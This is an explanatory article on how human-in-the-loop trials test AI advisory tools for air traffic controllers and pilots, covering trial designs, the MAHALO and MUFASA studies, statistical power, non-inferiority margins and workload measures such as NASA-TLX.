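# Human-in-the-loop trials as validation evidence for AI advisory tools in air traffic control and the cockpit

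## The tools, the operators and the kinds of trial

In a human-in-the-loop trial, air traffic controllers or pilots use a new tool on realistic traffic or flights while researchers record what they do. Developers run these trials before a tool goes into service, mostly in simulators and sometimes in live operation. The advisory tools covered here recommend an action or a plan, which a person may accept, change or reject. A growing number use artificial intelligence (AI). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched one such tool, SMART, in September 2026. It combines roughly 200 data streams to help traffic managers anticipate congestion and bad weather, according to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026).

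It is less clear how much a trial can prove about such a tool. A trial typically puts a few dozen people, often fewer, through some hours of traffic. Developers want to conclude from this that the tool will improve performance or safety over years of service, in which a few very rare events may matter more than everything else.

A trial tests the operator together with the tool, because the model's accuracy alone doesn't determine how often operators act on bad advice. Suppose one tool gives wrong advice 1% of the time and its users follow everything it recommends, so they act on bad advice in 1 case out of 100. Another tool is wrong 5% of the time, but its users catch nine errors in ten, so they act on bad advice in 1 case out of 200. By this count, the team with the less accurate tool does better, although the count leaves out the time its users spend checking and the good advice they reject.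 These numbers are invented, but electronic "glass" cockpits did at first bring a spate of automation-assisted accidents, according to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), an article from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation.

### Who decides what, and how fast

An en-route controller, also called an area controller, handles aircraft in the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. Most of the job is finding and solving conflicts. A conflict is a predicted event in which two aircraft come closer than the required minimum distance; if this actually happens, it is called a loss of separation. *The Area Controller*, an article in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes the work as a loop of scanning the airspace, making a plan, executing it and scanning again. The controller gives each aircraft a second or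 two per scan and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute. To solve a conflict, the controller can change an aircraft's level, turn it, send it direct to a later point on its route, or adjust its speed or its rate of climb.

Two controllers normally share a sector, or block of airspace. The planner controller agrees with neighbouring sectors, mostly by telephone, on how aircraft will enter and leave, and looks for conflicts before the aircraft arrive. The executive controller talks to the crews and issues clearances. The executive normally follows the planner's plan but may discuss and change it, according to SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*. The planner therefore works tens of minutes ahead and the executive a few minutes ahead, which matters for where a tool's advice should appear.

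The usual en-route minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. In the US, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 miles below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles at or above it, and allows 3 miles up to about 23,000 feet in certain areas with good surveillance. Above about 41,000 feet, the vertical minimum generally doubles to 2,000 feet, under the FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification*. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each approach each other at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they would close a 5-mile gap in less than 20 seconds.

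A tower controller manages the runways, the taxiways and the airspace close to the airport, mostly by looking out of the window. The controller decides which taxi route to give an aircraft, whether it may enter the runway or must hold short of it, and when it may take off or land. These decisions come within seconds or minutes of each other. SKYbrary's *The Tower Controller* adds that when a crew repeats a departure clearance back over the radio, the controller must listen for mistakes and correct them.

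Traffic-flow managers deal with numbers of flights, and rarely with a pair of aircraft. In Europe, their work starts a week or more before the day of operations, continues through the six days before it, and ends with adjustments on the day itself (Pierre, 2025, *ATFCM Operations Manual*). When demand will exceed what a sector can handle, they can hold flights on the ground, reroute them or space them out. SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)* recommends delaying aircraft on the ground rather than in the air. Airlines, airports and control centres confer on restrictions, and if they cannot agree, the flow position at the local control centre decides. EUROCONTROL's Network Manager remains responsible for measures that affect several centres.

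In the cockpit, the pilot in command makes the final decision, sometimes within seconds. For other decisions, such as whether and where to divert, the crew may have time to compare options and call the airline.

### What the tools advise

Conflict tools differ in how far ahead they look. According to SKYbrary's *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, medium-term conflict detection looks up to 20 or 30 minutes ahead and helps with planning. A tactical controller tool looks five to eight minutes ahead and checks whether the current clearances will keep aircraft apart. Short-term conflict alert gives one or two minutes' warning of an imminent loss of separation. These tools mainly detect conflicts, but some versions of the tactical tool also propose a solution, such as turning one aircraft 10 degrees to the right.

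It is hard to establish how many control centres have tools that suggest how to resolve conflicts. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that current tools predict flight paths and flag conflicts without suggesting what to do about them. According to SKYbrary, whether a tool makes suggestions depends on the local installation. The idea dates back to at least 1998, when the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* described a "descent advisor" that checked for conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and proposed changes of speed and altitude, then sideways manoeuvres if those would not work.

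Tools for flow managers forecast overload and recommend delays or new routes. In the tower, a system called Aimee monitors panoramic video of the airfield and alerts the controller to possible conflicts; its developers have tested it at London Heathrow and Singapore Changi, according to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*. Crews have long had collision warning systems such as TCAS, which issues instructions to climb or descend. Newer cockpit prototypes also help with slower decisions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes an assistant that helps a crew choose a diversion airport by weighing runway length, fuel, distance and passengers' connections. Another directs a startled pilot to the instruments that matter, during the 20 seconds or so in which a sudden event can disrupt thinking. The same research project includes a remote-tower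 assistant that does more than advise, since it can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

Tools described as "AI" work in quite different ways. Carvell and colleagues, at the UK air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, tested two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels, and an algorithm keeps adjusting these in search of a safe, efficient plan that gets the aircraft to its agreed exit. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents another agent, Mallard, which simplifies the search by restricting aircraft to predefined GPS-guided routes, so it has fewer options to choose from. Unlike these agents, a learned model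 gets its behaviour from data or from practice in simulation. No one writes down its rules, and a pilot or controller cannot follow how it reached its advice unless designers add an explanation.

In a trial, this difference matters mainly because of its effect on the person using the tool. NATS instructors marked Hawk higher than Falcon on controlling technique because Hawk's solutions looked more like what the college teaches. Falcon prioritised highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. A controller with seconds to judge a suggestion will probably find a familiar one easier to check, even when an unfamiliar one is better.

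### From fast-time simulation to live traffic

The cheapest test is a fast-time simulation, which runs on a computer faster than real time and uses models in place of people. It can cover far more traffic than any group of controllers could work through. But its programmers have to assume how operators will respond to the advice, and that response is much of what developers of an advisory tool need to find out.

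In a part-task experiment, participants do only one piece of the job. They might look at a simplified radar picture and accept or reject a series of proposed solutions, with no radio or telephone to answer. This lets researchers collect many decisions per person, but it removes the competing demands that make a controller miss things.

In a real-time simulation, licensed operators do the whole job, or most of it, at normal speed on realistic equipment. Staff known as pseudo-pilots play the crews, answering the radio and steering the simulated aircraft. ATC Network's *Advancing Air Traffic Management through Distributed Simulation* calls real-time simulation a primary method for testing new systems and procedures before they reach live traffic. Most evidence on how operators use AI advice comes from such simulations or from part-task experiments.

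In a shadow-mode trial, the tool runs on live data but its output does not affect operations. In a live trial, operators use the tool on real traffic. FlightGlobal reported that EUROCONTROL spent two years field-testing medium-term conflict detection, with live trials at the Maastricht, Malmö and Rome control centres.

Developers combine these tests because a more realistic one does not simply replace a less realistic one. Shadow mode includes real weather, real pilots and real errors, but nobody acts on the advice, so a simulation with real controllers can reveal more about reliance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* describes one set of improved conflict tools, which the European research partnership tested with a fast-time simulation, several real-time simulations and a shadow-mode trial.

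Some researchers use "human-in-the-loop" more loosely. In the tests by Carvell and colleagues, Hawk and Falcon controlled the simulated traffic alone while instructors watched and graded. The tests were demanding, but they did not show what a working controller would do with the agents' advice.

### Usable, better, safer

Developers may want a trial to support any of three claims. The most modest is that the tool is usable, meaning that operators can read the advice in time, understand it and fit it into their work. A stronger claim is that the tool improves performance, which requires comparison with a baseline in which operators do the same task without it. With the tool, they might solve conflicts earlier, cause less delay or have a lower workload (the mental demand of the task relative to their capacity). The third claim is that the tool makes operations safer, which concerns accidents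 and serious incidents in service, including kinds that do not appear in a simulator.

Evidence that a tool helps controllers plan does not show that it improves safety or productivity. After the European field tests, EUROCONTROL said the live trials had proved that medium-term conflict detection helps controllers plan, but it rightly said only that the tool had "the potential" to increase safety and productivity.

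Better performance can even reduce safety. Controllers who estimate a conflict in their heads add a buffer for error. With a precise tool, they can order smaller turns and let aircraft pass closer to the separation minimum. This saves fuel and time, but SKYbrary cautions that it leaves limited room if an aircraft deviates or a crew does not comply.

Avoiding any loss of separation in a simulator does not establish safety either. Hawk and Falcon each controlled three 30-minute exercises in January 2025, and Hawk repeated the assessment in August after revisions. By then its planning, coordination and controlling had all become satisfactory. Neither agent lost separation, but the assessor graded safety unsatisfactory every time. The comments on Hawk listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. In NATS training, "ensuring" separation means issuing clearances that would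 keep aircraft apart even if the controller gave no further instruction.

A single conflict shows where each claim can fail. SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* describes two aircraft on crossing routes. At equal speeds, one would be 20 nautical miles behind the other, but the one behind is 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile a minute. After 15 minutes the gap is 5 miles and still shrinking. A hypothetical tool with an eight-minute look-ahead would flag the conflict when the gap is about 13 miles and advise a 10-degree right turn for one of the aircraft.

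That output depends on a prediction of both flight paths, which may be wrong because the wind has changed or a controller has not entered a clearance into the system. Tests of model accuracy cover this step. Next, the executive controller has to notice the advice, perhaps while a crew is talking on the radio. If it appears too late or covers another aircraft's label, the tool fails on usability even if the prediction was good.

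The controller then has to judge the advice. The suggested turn may point the aircraft towards a third aircraft, or disrupt something the planner has just agreed with the next sector. Developers hope for appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The familiar danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume there is no problem when the tool gives none, instead of checking other information. The performance claim can fail at this point even if the advice is sound, since a controller working without the tool might have spotted the problem earlier and solved it with a small change of speed.

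The controller then speaks the clearance. The crew reads it back, the controller listens for errors, and the pilots set the new heading, or ask for something else if a storm is in the way. These steps delay the turn. An aircraft flying at 480 knots moves sideways by about 1.4 nautical miles for every minute it spends on a heading 10 degrees off its old one, so a turn made two minutes late loses nearly 3 miles of sideways displacement, more than half the required minimum separation.

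The safety claim depends on the conflicts the tool never shows as well as those it helps the team solve. In its guidance on the tactical tool, SKYbrary tells controllers that the absence of a warning assures them there is no conflict at that moment. But it also warns them against over-reliance, because versions that use only surveillance data are unreliable for climbing and descending aircraft whose speed changes a lot. A controller who has come to treat a blank display as an all-clear may not look again until the short-term alert goes off, with a minute or two left.

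## How a trial is designed

Whether a trial can support a claim about usability, performance or safety depends largely on choices researchers make before the trial begins. MAHALO, a European research project on AI advice for en-route controllers, is a useful example because its team described those choices in detail, including some that limited what it could conclude. The team ran its trials in two rounds between December 2021 and April 2022, according to *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*.

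The project investigated whether an AI tool should solve conflicts the way the individual controller would, explain its advice, or do both. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, compared three kinds of advice. Personal advice imitated the controller's own past solutions, and group advice imitated those of all the controllers in the study. Optimised advice came from an algorithm that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

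The team also varied the explanation. At the lowest level, the controller saw only a line showing the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings that would cause a conflict, and the highest level added a short text giving the tool's target separation. This made nine combinations, and every controller worked with all of them. In such a within-participants design, researchers compare each person's results across the combinations, so differences in skill between people largely cancel out. However, earlier runs can affect later ones.

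### The claim and the hypothesis

A useful hypothesis specifies what will change, compared with what, and on which measure. Early in development, researchers may not need one. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. One controller remarked that Hawk had flagged an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, although the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. Developers can act on such a remark immediately, but without a baseline, these sessions cannot support a claim about performance.

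MAHALO's researchers published their hypotheses before the trials, which makes it harder to single out whichever measure happens to come out well. In *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) predicted that controllers would more readily accept advice that matched their own solutions or came with a fuller explanation. They also expected controllers to trust optimised advice less than personal advice, but trust is not among the seven measures in the full results. They further predicted that more personal or better explained advice would lower both workload and acceptance. The prediction of lower acceptance contradicts the first prediction and is probably a slip, but it means that either a rise or a fall in acceptance can count as a success.

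None of these hypotheses involved comparing controllers with and without advice, so MAHALO's design could only show which kind of advice controllers preferred.

### Who takes part

*A narrative review on in-flight use of consumer sleep technologies* reports that aviation researchers usually recruit whoever is available, because a truly random sample of pilots or other aviation professionals is nearly impossible to get. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic about new technology than their colleagues. The bias is worse if they helped design the tool, since they know its quirks and have a stake in its success. Testing the tool with them shows only how well it works for people who helped design it. Developers need these operators' help earlier, but should recruit others for the trial, preferably from other control centres.

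The controllers in MAHALO averaged 21 years of experience in the Italian group and 16.5 in the Swedish one. Published counts of how many took part differ. Westin and colleagues give 34, but excluded two because of erroneous data, which left 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give 35 in one place and 36 in another. The training data for the second group model fit the higher number, since 1,296 recorded solutions at 36 per controller make 36 controllers. Losing a few people may be harmless, but researchers should report when and why each one left, because those who struggle with a tool may be more likely to drop out.

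### The simulator and the traffic

MAHALO's simulator ran on a laptop connected to a 28-inch screen, with a radar display modelled on the one at the Maastricht control centre. Controllers sent clearances by datalink, so they had no radio to answer. The simulator can also model wind and delayed pilot responses, but the team left out some of its features to keep the experiment controlled, according to MAHALO's *Project Deliverables*. These simplifications make it easier to detect a difference between two kinds of advice, but they leave controllers with fewer competing demands, as in a part-task experiment.

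Each run contained a single conflict between two aircraft at the same level. Without action, they would have reached the same point at the same time, so neither a left nor a right turn had an initial advantage. The sector was about 100 nautical miles across and held up to 22 aircraft. In the pre-test, each controller solved six different conflicts by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, in the main experiment, the controllers got advice on two of those conflicts, nine times each. Each controller was available for only three hours, so the team could not add more runs.

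Scenarios can unintentionally favour a tool. MAHALO's tool advised a turn for one aircraft, and both conflicts had workable solutions of that kind. Yet *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's summary of the project on CORDIS, notes that some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft slightly. A harder test would include conflicts in which a storm blocks the turn or a change of level works better. Developers can reduce the problem by having outsiders write the scenarios or by drawing them from recorded traffic, and by finalising them before they finish tuning the tool.

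MAHALO gave personal advice an advantage by reusing the pre-test conflicts, because the researchers already knew how each controller had solved them. A tool in service would have to predict a controller's preference in new conflicts. The machine-learning models of individual controllers did not work well enough because there was too little data, so the team built the personal advice from patterns it found in each controller's recorded solutions. MAHALO therefore tested how controllers respond to personal advice, but not whether a learned model can produce it.

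An earlier European project, MUFASA, had taken this idea further and used no algorithm. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 controllers at Shannon, in Ireland, solved a series of short scenarios by hand. Two weeks later they received advice they believed was automated. Half of it replayed their own solutions and half replayed a colleague's different but workable ones. To hide this, the researchers rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and no controller reported recognizing their own work. They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', and responded in an average of 4.9 and 5.9 seconds respectively.

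The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. This may reflect inconsistency in how people solve the same conflict rather than a bias against automation. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn had 14 Swedish controllers and trainees solve one conflict four times by hand, with dummy scenarios in between to disguise the repetition. Ten of the 14 followed at least one broad pattern all four times, but only three turned one aircraft to the right every time. Researchers who want to interpret rejected advice should first measure how much operators' solutions vary without advice.

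### Training, baseline and order

Operators with too little training on a tool spend the trial learning how to use it, and the results will make the tool look worse than it is. If operators train on the scenarios used in the trial, they may remember the answers. MUFASA's researchers gave each controller 16 training runs before the 16 manual runs that counted.

What researchers tell operators about the tool also matters. In MUFASA, they said that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged operators to look for their own preferred solution. An operator who has been told that the advice is always safe has little reason to check it. Westin argues that the instruction should not have affected the comparison between the two kinds of advice, which seems right. But it means the acceptance rates reflect operators' preferences more than their vigilance.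 Testing vigilance requires planted failures, meaning wrong advice that researchers insert on purpose.

The baseline should be the equipment and procedures that operators use today. PROSA's *Human Performance Assessment Report*, for a project on sharing air traffic services between centres, lists understanding the baseline, the proposed solution and the assumptions as the first step of the European process for assessing human performance. A weak baseline can exaggerate a tool's benefit. For example, if a centre already has medium-term conflict detection and developers compare a new tool with a bare radar screen, the measured benefit will include warnings that controllers already receive.

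New advisory tools often come with a new display, and the display alone can change how people work. Several controllers in MUFASA said that the display's diagram of safe and unsafe headings led them to use speed changes, which they rarely do in en-route airspace. Several also felt that the diagram was driving their decisions, and assessed conflicts less thoroughly when busy. A trial can separate the effect of the display from the effect of the advice by comparing three conditions: the current equipment, the new display without advice, and the new display with advice.

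MAHALO's main experiment had no unassisted condition, and even its "baseline" level of explanation included advice. The pre-test is a poor substitute because it took place weeks earlier, and in the main experiment an automated agent also handled routine tasks such as handovers, climbs and descents. Any difference between the two sessions could come from practice or having fewer tasks, as well as from the advice. MAHALO therefore cannot show that any of its advice made controllers faster, safer or less busy than no advice.

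The order of runs matters because people improve with practice and then get tired or bored. If every controller works first without the tool and then with it, improvement from practice can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. MUFASA's manual runs always came first, and Westin acknowledges that this could have affected the results. Any such effect would matter most for a comparison between manual and assisted work.

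The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means giving different people the conditions in different orders. In a Latin square with three conditions, one controller works in the order ABC, the next in BCA and the third in CAB, so each condition comes first, second and third equally often. But this square does not balance which condition follows which. A comes directly before B in two of the three orders but never directly after it. If strange advice in condition A makes people warier in condition B, the comparison will still be biased.

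MAHALO used a Latin square to order its 18 runs. Complete balance was impossible with the 14 Swedish controllers because nine combinations require a multiple of nine participants. A Latin square also cannot remove the effects of repetition. By the last run, each controller had met each of the two conflicts 15 times, counting the pre-test. Rotating the map may keep controllers from recognizing the conflicts for a while, but the later runs probably provide little evidence of how people handle an unfamiliar conflict.

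### What MAHALO found

The controller could accept each piece of advice, change the heading a little, or alter the advice more substantially. The simulation then paused while the controller rated the advice. Westin and colleagues reported that the results varied by country and by the angle at which the two aircraft crossed.

| Trial and crossing angle | Acceptance | Agreement | Response time | Workload |
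|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Controllers mostly accepted optimised advice as given and nudged the rest | Highest for optimised advice | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Italy, 134° | No significant effect | Fuller explanation raised it for group advice and lowered it for the other two | No significant effect | Higher as advice became less personal |
| Sweden, 68° | Controllers mostly accepted personal advice as given; they often nudged optimised advice and nudged or reversed group advice | Lowest for group advice | Faster for personal than for group advice | No significant effect |
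| Sweden, 134° | Controllers mostly accepted personal and group advice as given and often changed optimised advice | Lowest for optimised advice | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The workload result is weak. The overall test was only just significant (p = 0.044), but the largest difference between any two kinds of advice was not significant (p = 0.072).

At the 68-degree crossing, Italian controllers preferred optimised advice to personal advice, contrary to the prediction. The most likely reason is that the optimised advice differed between Italy and Sweden. In Italy, it came about 20 seconds into the run, with a turn of around 15 degrees and a target separation of roughly 7 nautical miles. In Sweden, it came after more than a minute and a half, with a target separation of about 10.5 miles. Controllers may have been responding to the timing, the size of the turn or the separation,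 and the design makes it impossible to tell which. The personal advice may also have been a poor match for the controllers' own solutions. At the same Italian crossing, they changed the separation by an average of 1.62 miles when given personal advice, compared with 0.54 miles when given optimised advice.

Other details of the procedure affect what these numbers mean. Controllers in Italy had no button for rejecting advice, so the acceptance measure there could not record an outright refusal. The pauses gave people a rest that real traffic would not, so workload was less able to build up. During each pause, controllers also rated whether the system had solved the conflict as they would have. Answering that question 18 times probably made them pay more attention to the match with their own solution, which was the factor under study.

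Explanation had no significant effect of its own on any measure, though acceptance tended, if anything, to fall with more explanation. Westin and colleagues suggest that a fuller explanation let controllers see the tool's exact target separation, and so how far it differed from the one they preferred. If so, explanation should raise acceptance of advice that suits the situation and lower it for advice that does not. In Sweden there was also little room for improvement, because even at the lowest level of explanation, the middle half of the understanding ratings for personal advice lay between 5 and 6 on a six-point scale.

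To make sense of the mixed results, the researchers split the controllers in each country into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the one the optimised advice aimed for. Seven measures, two conflicts in each of two countries and three levels of explanation give 84 possible comparisons, and chance alone would make about four of them significant at the 5% level. The paper lists 11 significant comparisons, and in ten of them the controllers whose habits were closer to the advice responded more favourably. The pattern is plausible, but a new trial would need to confirm it because the researchers chose the split after seeing how controllers' separations were distributed, and each half contained only seven or nine people.

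MAHALO's conclusions go further than its design allows. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. CORDIS reports more cautiously that personalisation affected controllers' responses "not in a uniform direction". Cocchioni and colleagues, who drew 20 guidelines from the project, add that explanation isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. But MAHALO varied the style of the advice and the amount of explanation, not whether the advice was right. Explanation may be most useful when the advice is wrong, since it could help the controller notice the error.

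### How small an effect a trial can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a within-participants trial, the analysis uses the difference between each person's average with the tool and their average without it. The standardised effect, d, is the mean of these differences divided by their standard deviation.

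With n people, the standard error of the mean difference is its standard deviation divided by √n. For a result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the observed mean has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true mean has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Adding the two gives 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest effect that a trial finds with 80% power is roughly

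d = 2.8 / √n.

For eight people this gives 0.99, and for 32 people 0.50. The formula slightly understates the smallest detectable effect because it treats the standard deviation as known, when researchers have to estimate it from the same few people. With eight people, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.36 standard errors. The corrected smallest detectable effects are about 1.16 for eight people and 0.51 for 32. Suppose the tool changes response times by an amount that varies between controllers with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. A trial of eight could then reliably detect an average change only if it was at least 2.3 seconds, while a trial of 32 could detect a change of about 1 second.

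These are large effects by the standards of psychology. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth finding. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes 52 people, and with ten people the chance of detecting it is only 24%. MAHALO's researchers could not pool all 32 controllers, because the advice and the buttons differed between countries. In a simple comparison of two conditions, they could reliably detect effects of about 0.70 or larger with the 18 controllers in Italy, and about 0.81 or larger with the 14 in Sweden. MAHALO could therefore easily have missed a moderate effect of explanation, in either direction.

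*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* later returned to MUFASA's question with nine trainees. They again accepted their own solutions more often than other people's, to a similar degree as in earlier studies, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test statistic that Westin reports for MUFASA implies an effect size of about 0.8 for acceptance. If that was the true size, a trial of nine people had less than a 60% chance of detecting it, so the two results don't conflict.

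Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With eight people, an observed effect has to exceed about 0.84 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.4, every significant result in the tool's favour will be at least double that. Developers who use such a result to set the size of their next trial will again recruit too few people.

More runs per person help, but only up to a point. The variance of the differences has two parts:

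variance of differences = Vp + 2Vr / m,

where Vp is how much the tool's true effect varies between people, Vr is how much one person varies from run to run, and m is the number of runs in each condition. Suppose the standard deviations behind Vp and Vr are 1 second and 2 seconds. With one run per condition, the differences have a standard deviation of 3 seconds. With nine runs it falls to 1.4 seconds, but no number of runs can bring it below 1 second. Only more people can reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between people. MAHALO's 32 controllers played 576 runs between them, which is still very different from testing 576 controllers.

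### When the claim is "no worse"

Developers sometimes want to show that a tool saves fuel or time without making operations less safe. Finding no significant difference in a safety measure with and without the tool is not enough to show this, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. The smaller the trial, the more likely it is to miss one. Medical researchers often mistake such a result for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies that investigated or concluded equivalence, in which 59 claimed it after an ordinary test had merely failed to find a difference.

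A hypothetical trial measures how much time is left before a loss of separation when the controller acts. Its eight controllers average 2 seconds less with the tool than without it, and the differences have a standard deviation of 8 seconds. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.7 seconds more time to 8.7 seconds less. The interval includes zero, so the result is "not significant", but it is also compatible with the tool reducing the average time left by 8.7 seconds. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by 2.3 nautical miles in that time.

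A non-inferiority trial reverses the burden of proof by requiring researchers to show that the tool is not worse than the baseline by more than a margin, M. They set M before the trial as the largest loss they would accept. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* writes the condition as C − T < M, where C is the average score in the baseline condition and T is the average with the tool, on a scale where higher is better. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the loss has to lie below M. A small sample widens the interval, which makes it harder for the developer to pass. With a margin of 5 seconds, the trial of eight controllers fails. If 32 controllers produced the same average and spread, the upper end of the interval would be 4.9 seconds and the tool would just pass.

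The margin also determines how many people the trial needs. If the tool is no better or worse than the baseline, the number is roughly (2.8 × standard deviation / M)². In the example above, the trial would need about 20 controllers with a margin of 5 seconds and about 80 with a margin of 2.5 seconds. Developers therefore have a reason to choose a wide margin, and should have to justify their choice before they see any data. *Validity evidence for the new ENDO Mentor Suite*, which compares two simulators for testing surgeons, used margins of 0.3 standard deviations for scores and 5 percentage points for pass rates.

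Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes a common rule that limits the margin to half of the benefit the existing treatment has reliably shown over no treatment. If earlier trials had established that a centre's current conflict tool gives controllers at least 6 extra seconds, the margin for its replacement would be at most 3 seconds. With a larger margin, the new tool could lose most of that benefit and still pass. Even with a strict margin, performance can decline over successive versions if developers compare each new tool only with the last, because each may be slightly worse. Comparing every new version with the same well-established baseline avoids this.

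Careless work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass, whereas in an ordinary trial it usually hides the benefit researchers hope to find. If controllers barely look at the tool, the two conditions will be nearly the same and the tool will seem harmless. Researchers should therefore record whether people used it. Axelsson discusses analysing the results twice, once for everyone and once for those who followed the procedure as intended. However, people who follow the procedure may differ from those who don't, which weakens the second analysis.

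Easy traffic causes the same problem. If every controller solves every conflict with minutes to spare, a harmful tool and a harmless one will produce the same scores. Researchers can check for this by including a condition that should make performance worse. MUFASA's researchers did a simple version of this check by varying the amount of traffic and confirming that controllers rated the busier scenarios as harder. If a trial's safety measure stays the same even in heavier traffic, the trial cannot show that the tool is safe.

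## Measuring workload, situation awareness and trust

Most trials contain too few losses of separation for researchers to compare two conditions by counting them. If controllers lose separation in one run out of 100, a trial of 32 runs (eight controllers working four each) has a 72% chance of containing no losses. Researchers therefore also measure the operator's state of mind, usually as workload, situation awareness and trust in the tool. Every run yields a result on these measures, but inferring safety from that result requires several further assumptions.

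### Workload

The most common workload measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a run, the operator rates six sources of load: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), own performance, effort and frustration. The operator marks each rating on a line with 20 divisions, which is scored from 0 to 100. On the performance line, a low score means good performance. Under the procedure in NASA's manual, the operator also compares all 15 pairs of sources and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A source's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by 15.

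The ratings below are invented. They come from one controller who works similar traffic without and with an advisory tool.

| Source of load | Weight | Rating without the tool | Rating with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 60 |
| Temporal demand | 4 | 70 | 50 |
| Effort | 3 | 60 | 50 |
| Own performance | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Frustration | 1 | 40 | 75 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 10 | 10 |
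| Overall score | | 64.0 | 52.3 |

Without the tool, the score is (5×80 + 4×70 + 3×60 + 2×30 + 1×40 + 0×10) / 15 = 64. With the tool, it falls by almost 12 points, which suggests an improvement. The score barely reflects the near doubling of the controller's frustration, because frustration has a weight of only 1.

The size of the drop also depends on how the ratings are combined. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 48.3 without the tool and 45.8 with it, a drop of only 2.5. If they collect new weights after the assisted run, the controller might rank frustration first and move the sources above it down a place. The assisted score would then be 59.7, a drop of 4.3. NASA allows one set of weights for different versions of a task if the sources of load stay much the same. An advisory tool may change them, for example if the controller checks advice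 instead of searching for conflicts. Researchers should therefore choose a method before the trial and publish all six ratings.

The NASA-TLX weights are crude. A controller who compares the six sources of load consistently always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the biggest source gets exactly a third of the total weight, however dominant it was. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* challenges combining the ratings at all. An average treats a step from 20 to 30 as equal to a step from 70 to 80, and operators may not use the scale that way. *Design Matters* (2025) warns that researchers differ in how they draw the scale and round the marks, which may bias results.

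NASA-TLX gives one score for a whole run or segment, so it can miss a short peak in workload. The Instantaneous Self-Assessment scale (ISA), which comes from British air traffic control, measures workload during the run. At fixed intervals, often every two minutes, the controller presses one of five buttons, from 1 for under-used to 5 for overloaded. Averaging these ratings can also hide peaks, because a run of steady 3s may have the same mean as one that swings between 1 and 5. Controllers are most likely to ignore the prompt when they are busiest, so researchers who leave out the missed responses will underestimate the peaks.

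The Bedford scale, from the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Bedford in England, measures spare capacity. A pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers narrow the choice to a small group of descriptions, and the pilot picks a rating from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (task abandoned). Ratings of 7 to 9 mean that the pilot could do the task but the workload was not tolerable. This makes a single rating easier to interpret than a NASA-TLX score such as 52. But the steps between ratings are not equal, so a median summarises them better than a mean.

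All three scales rely on the operator's own judgement. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, define workload as the cost to the operator of reaching a certain level of performance. They acknowledge that there is no standard of "actual" workload to check a rating against. People may also differ in what they rate, such as how hard the task was or how hard they tried. But Hart and Staveland also write that people who disagree widely about the numbers rank tasks in quite a consistent order. This favours trials in which the same people work with and without the tool, but doesn't support a fixed threshold, such as treating any score below 50 as acceptable.

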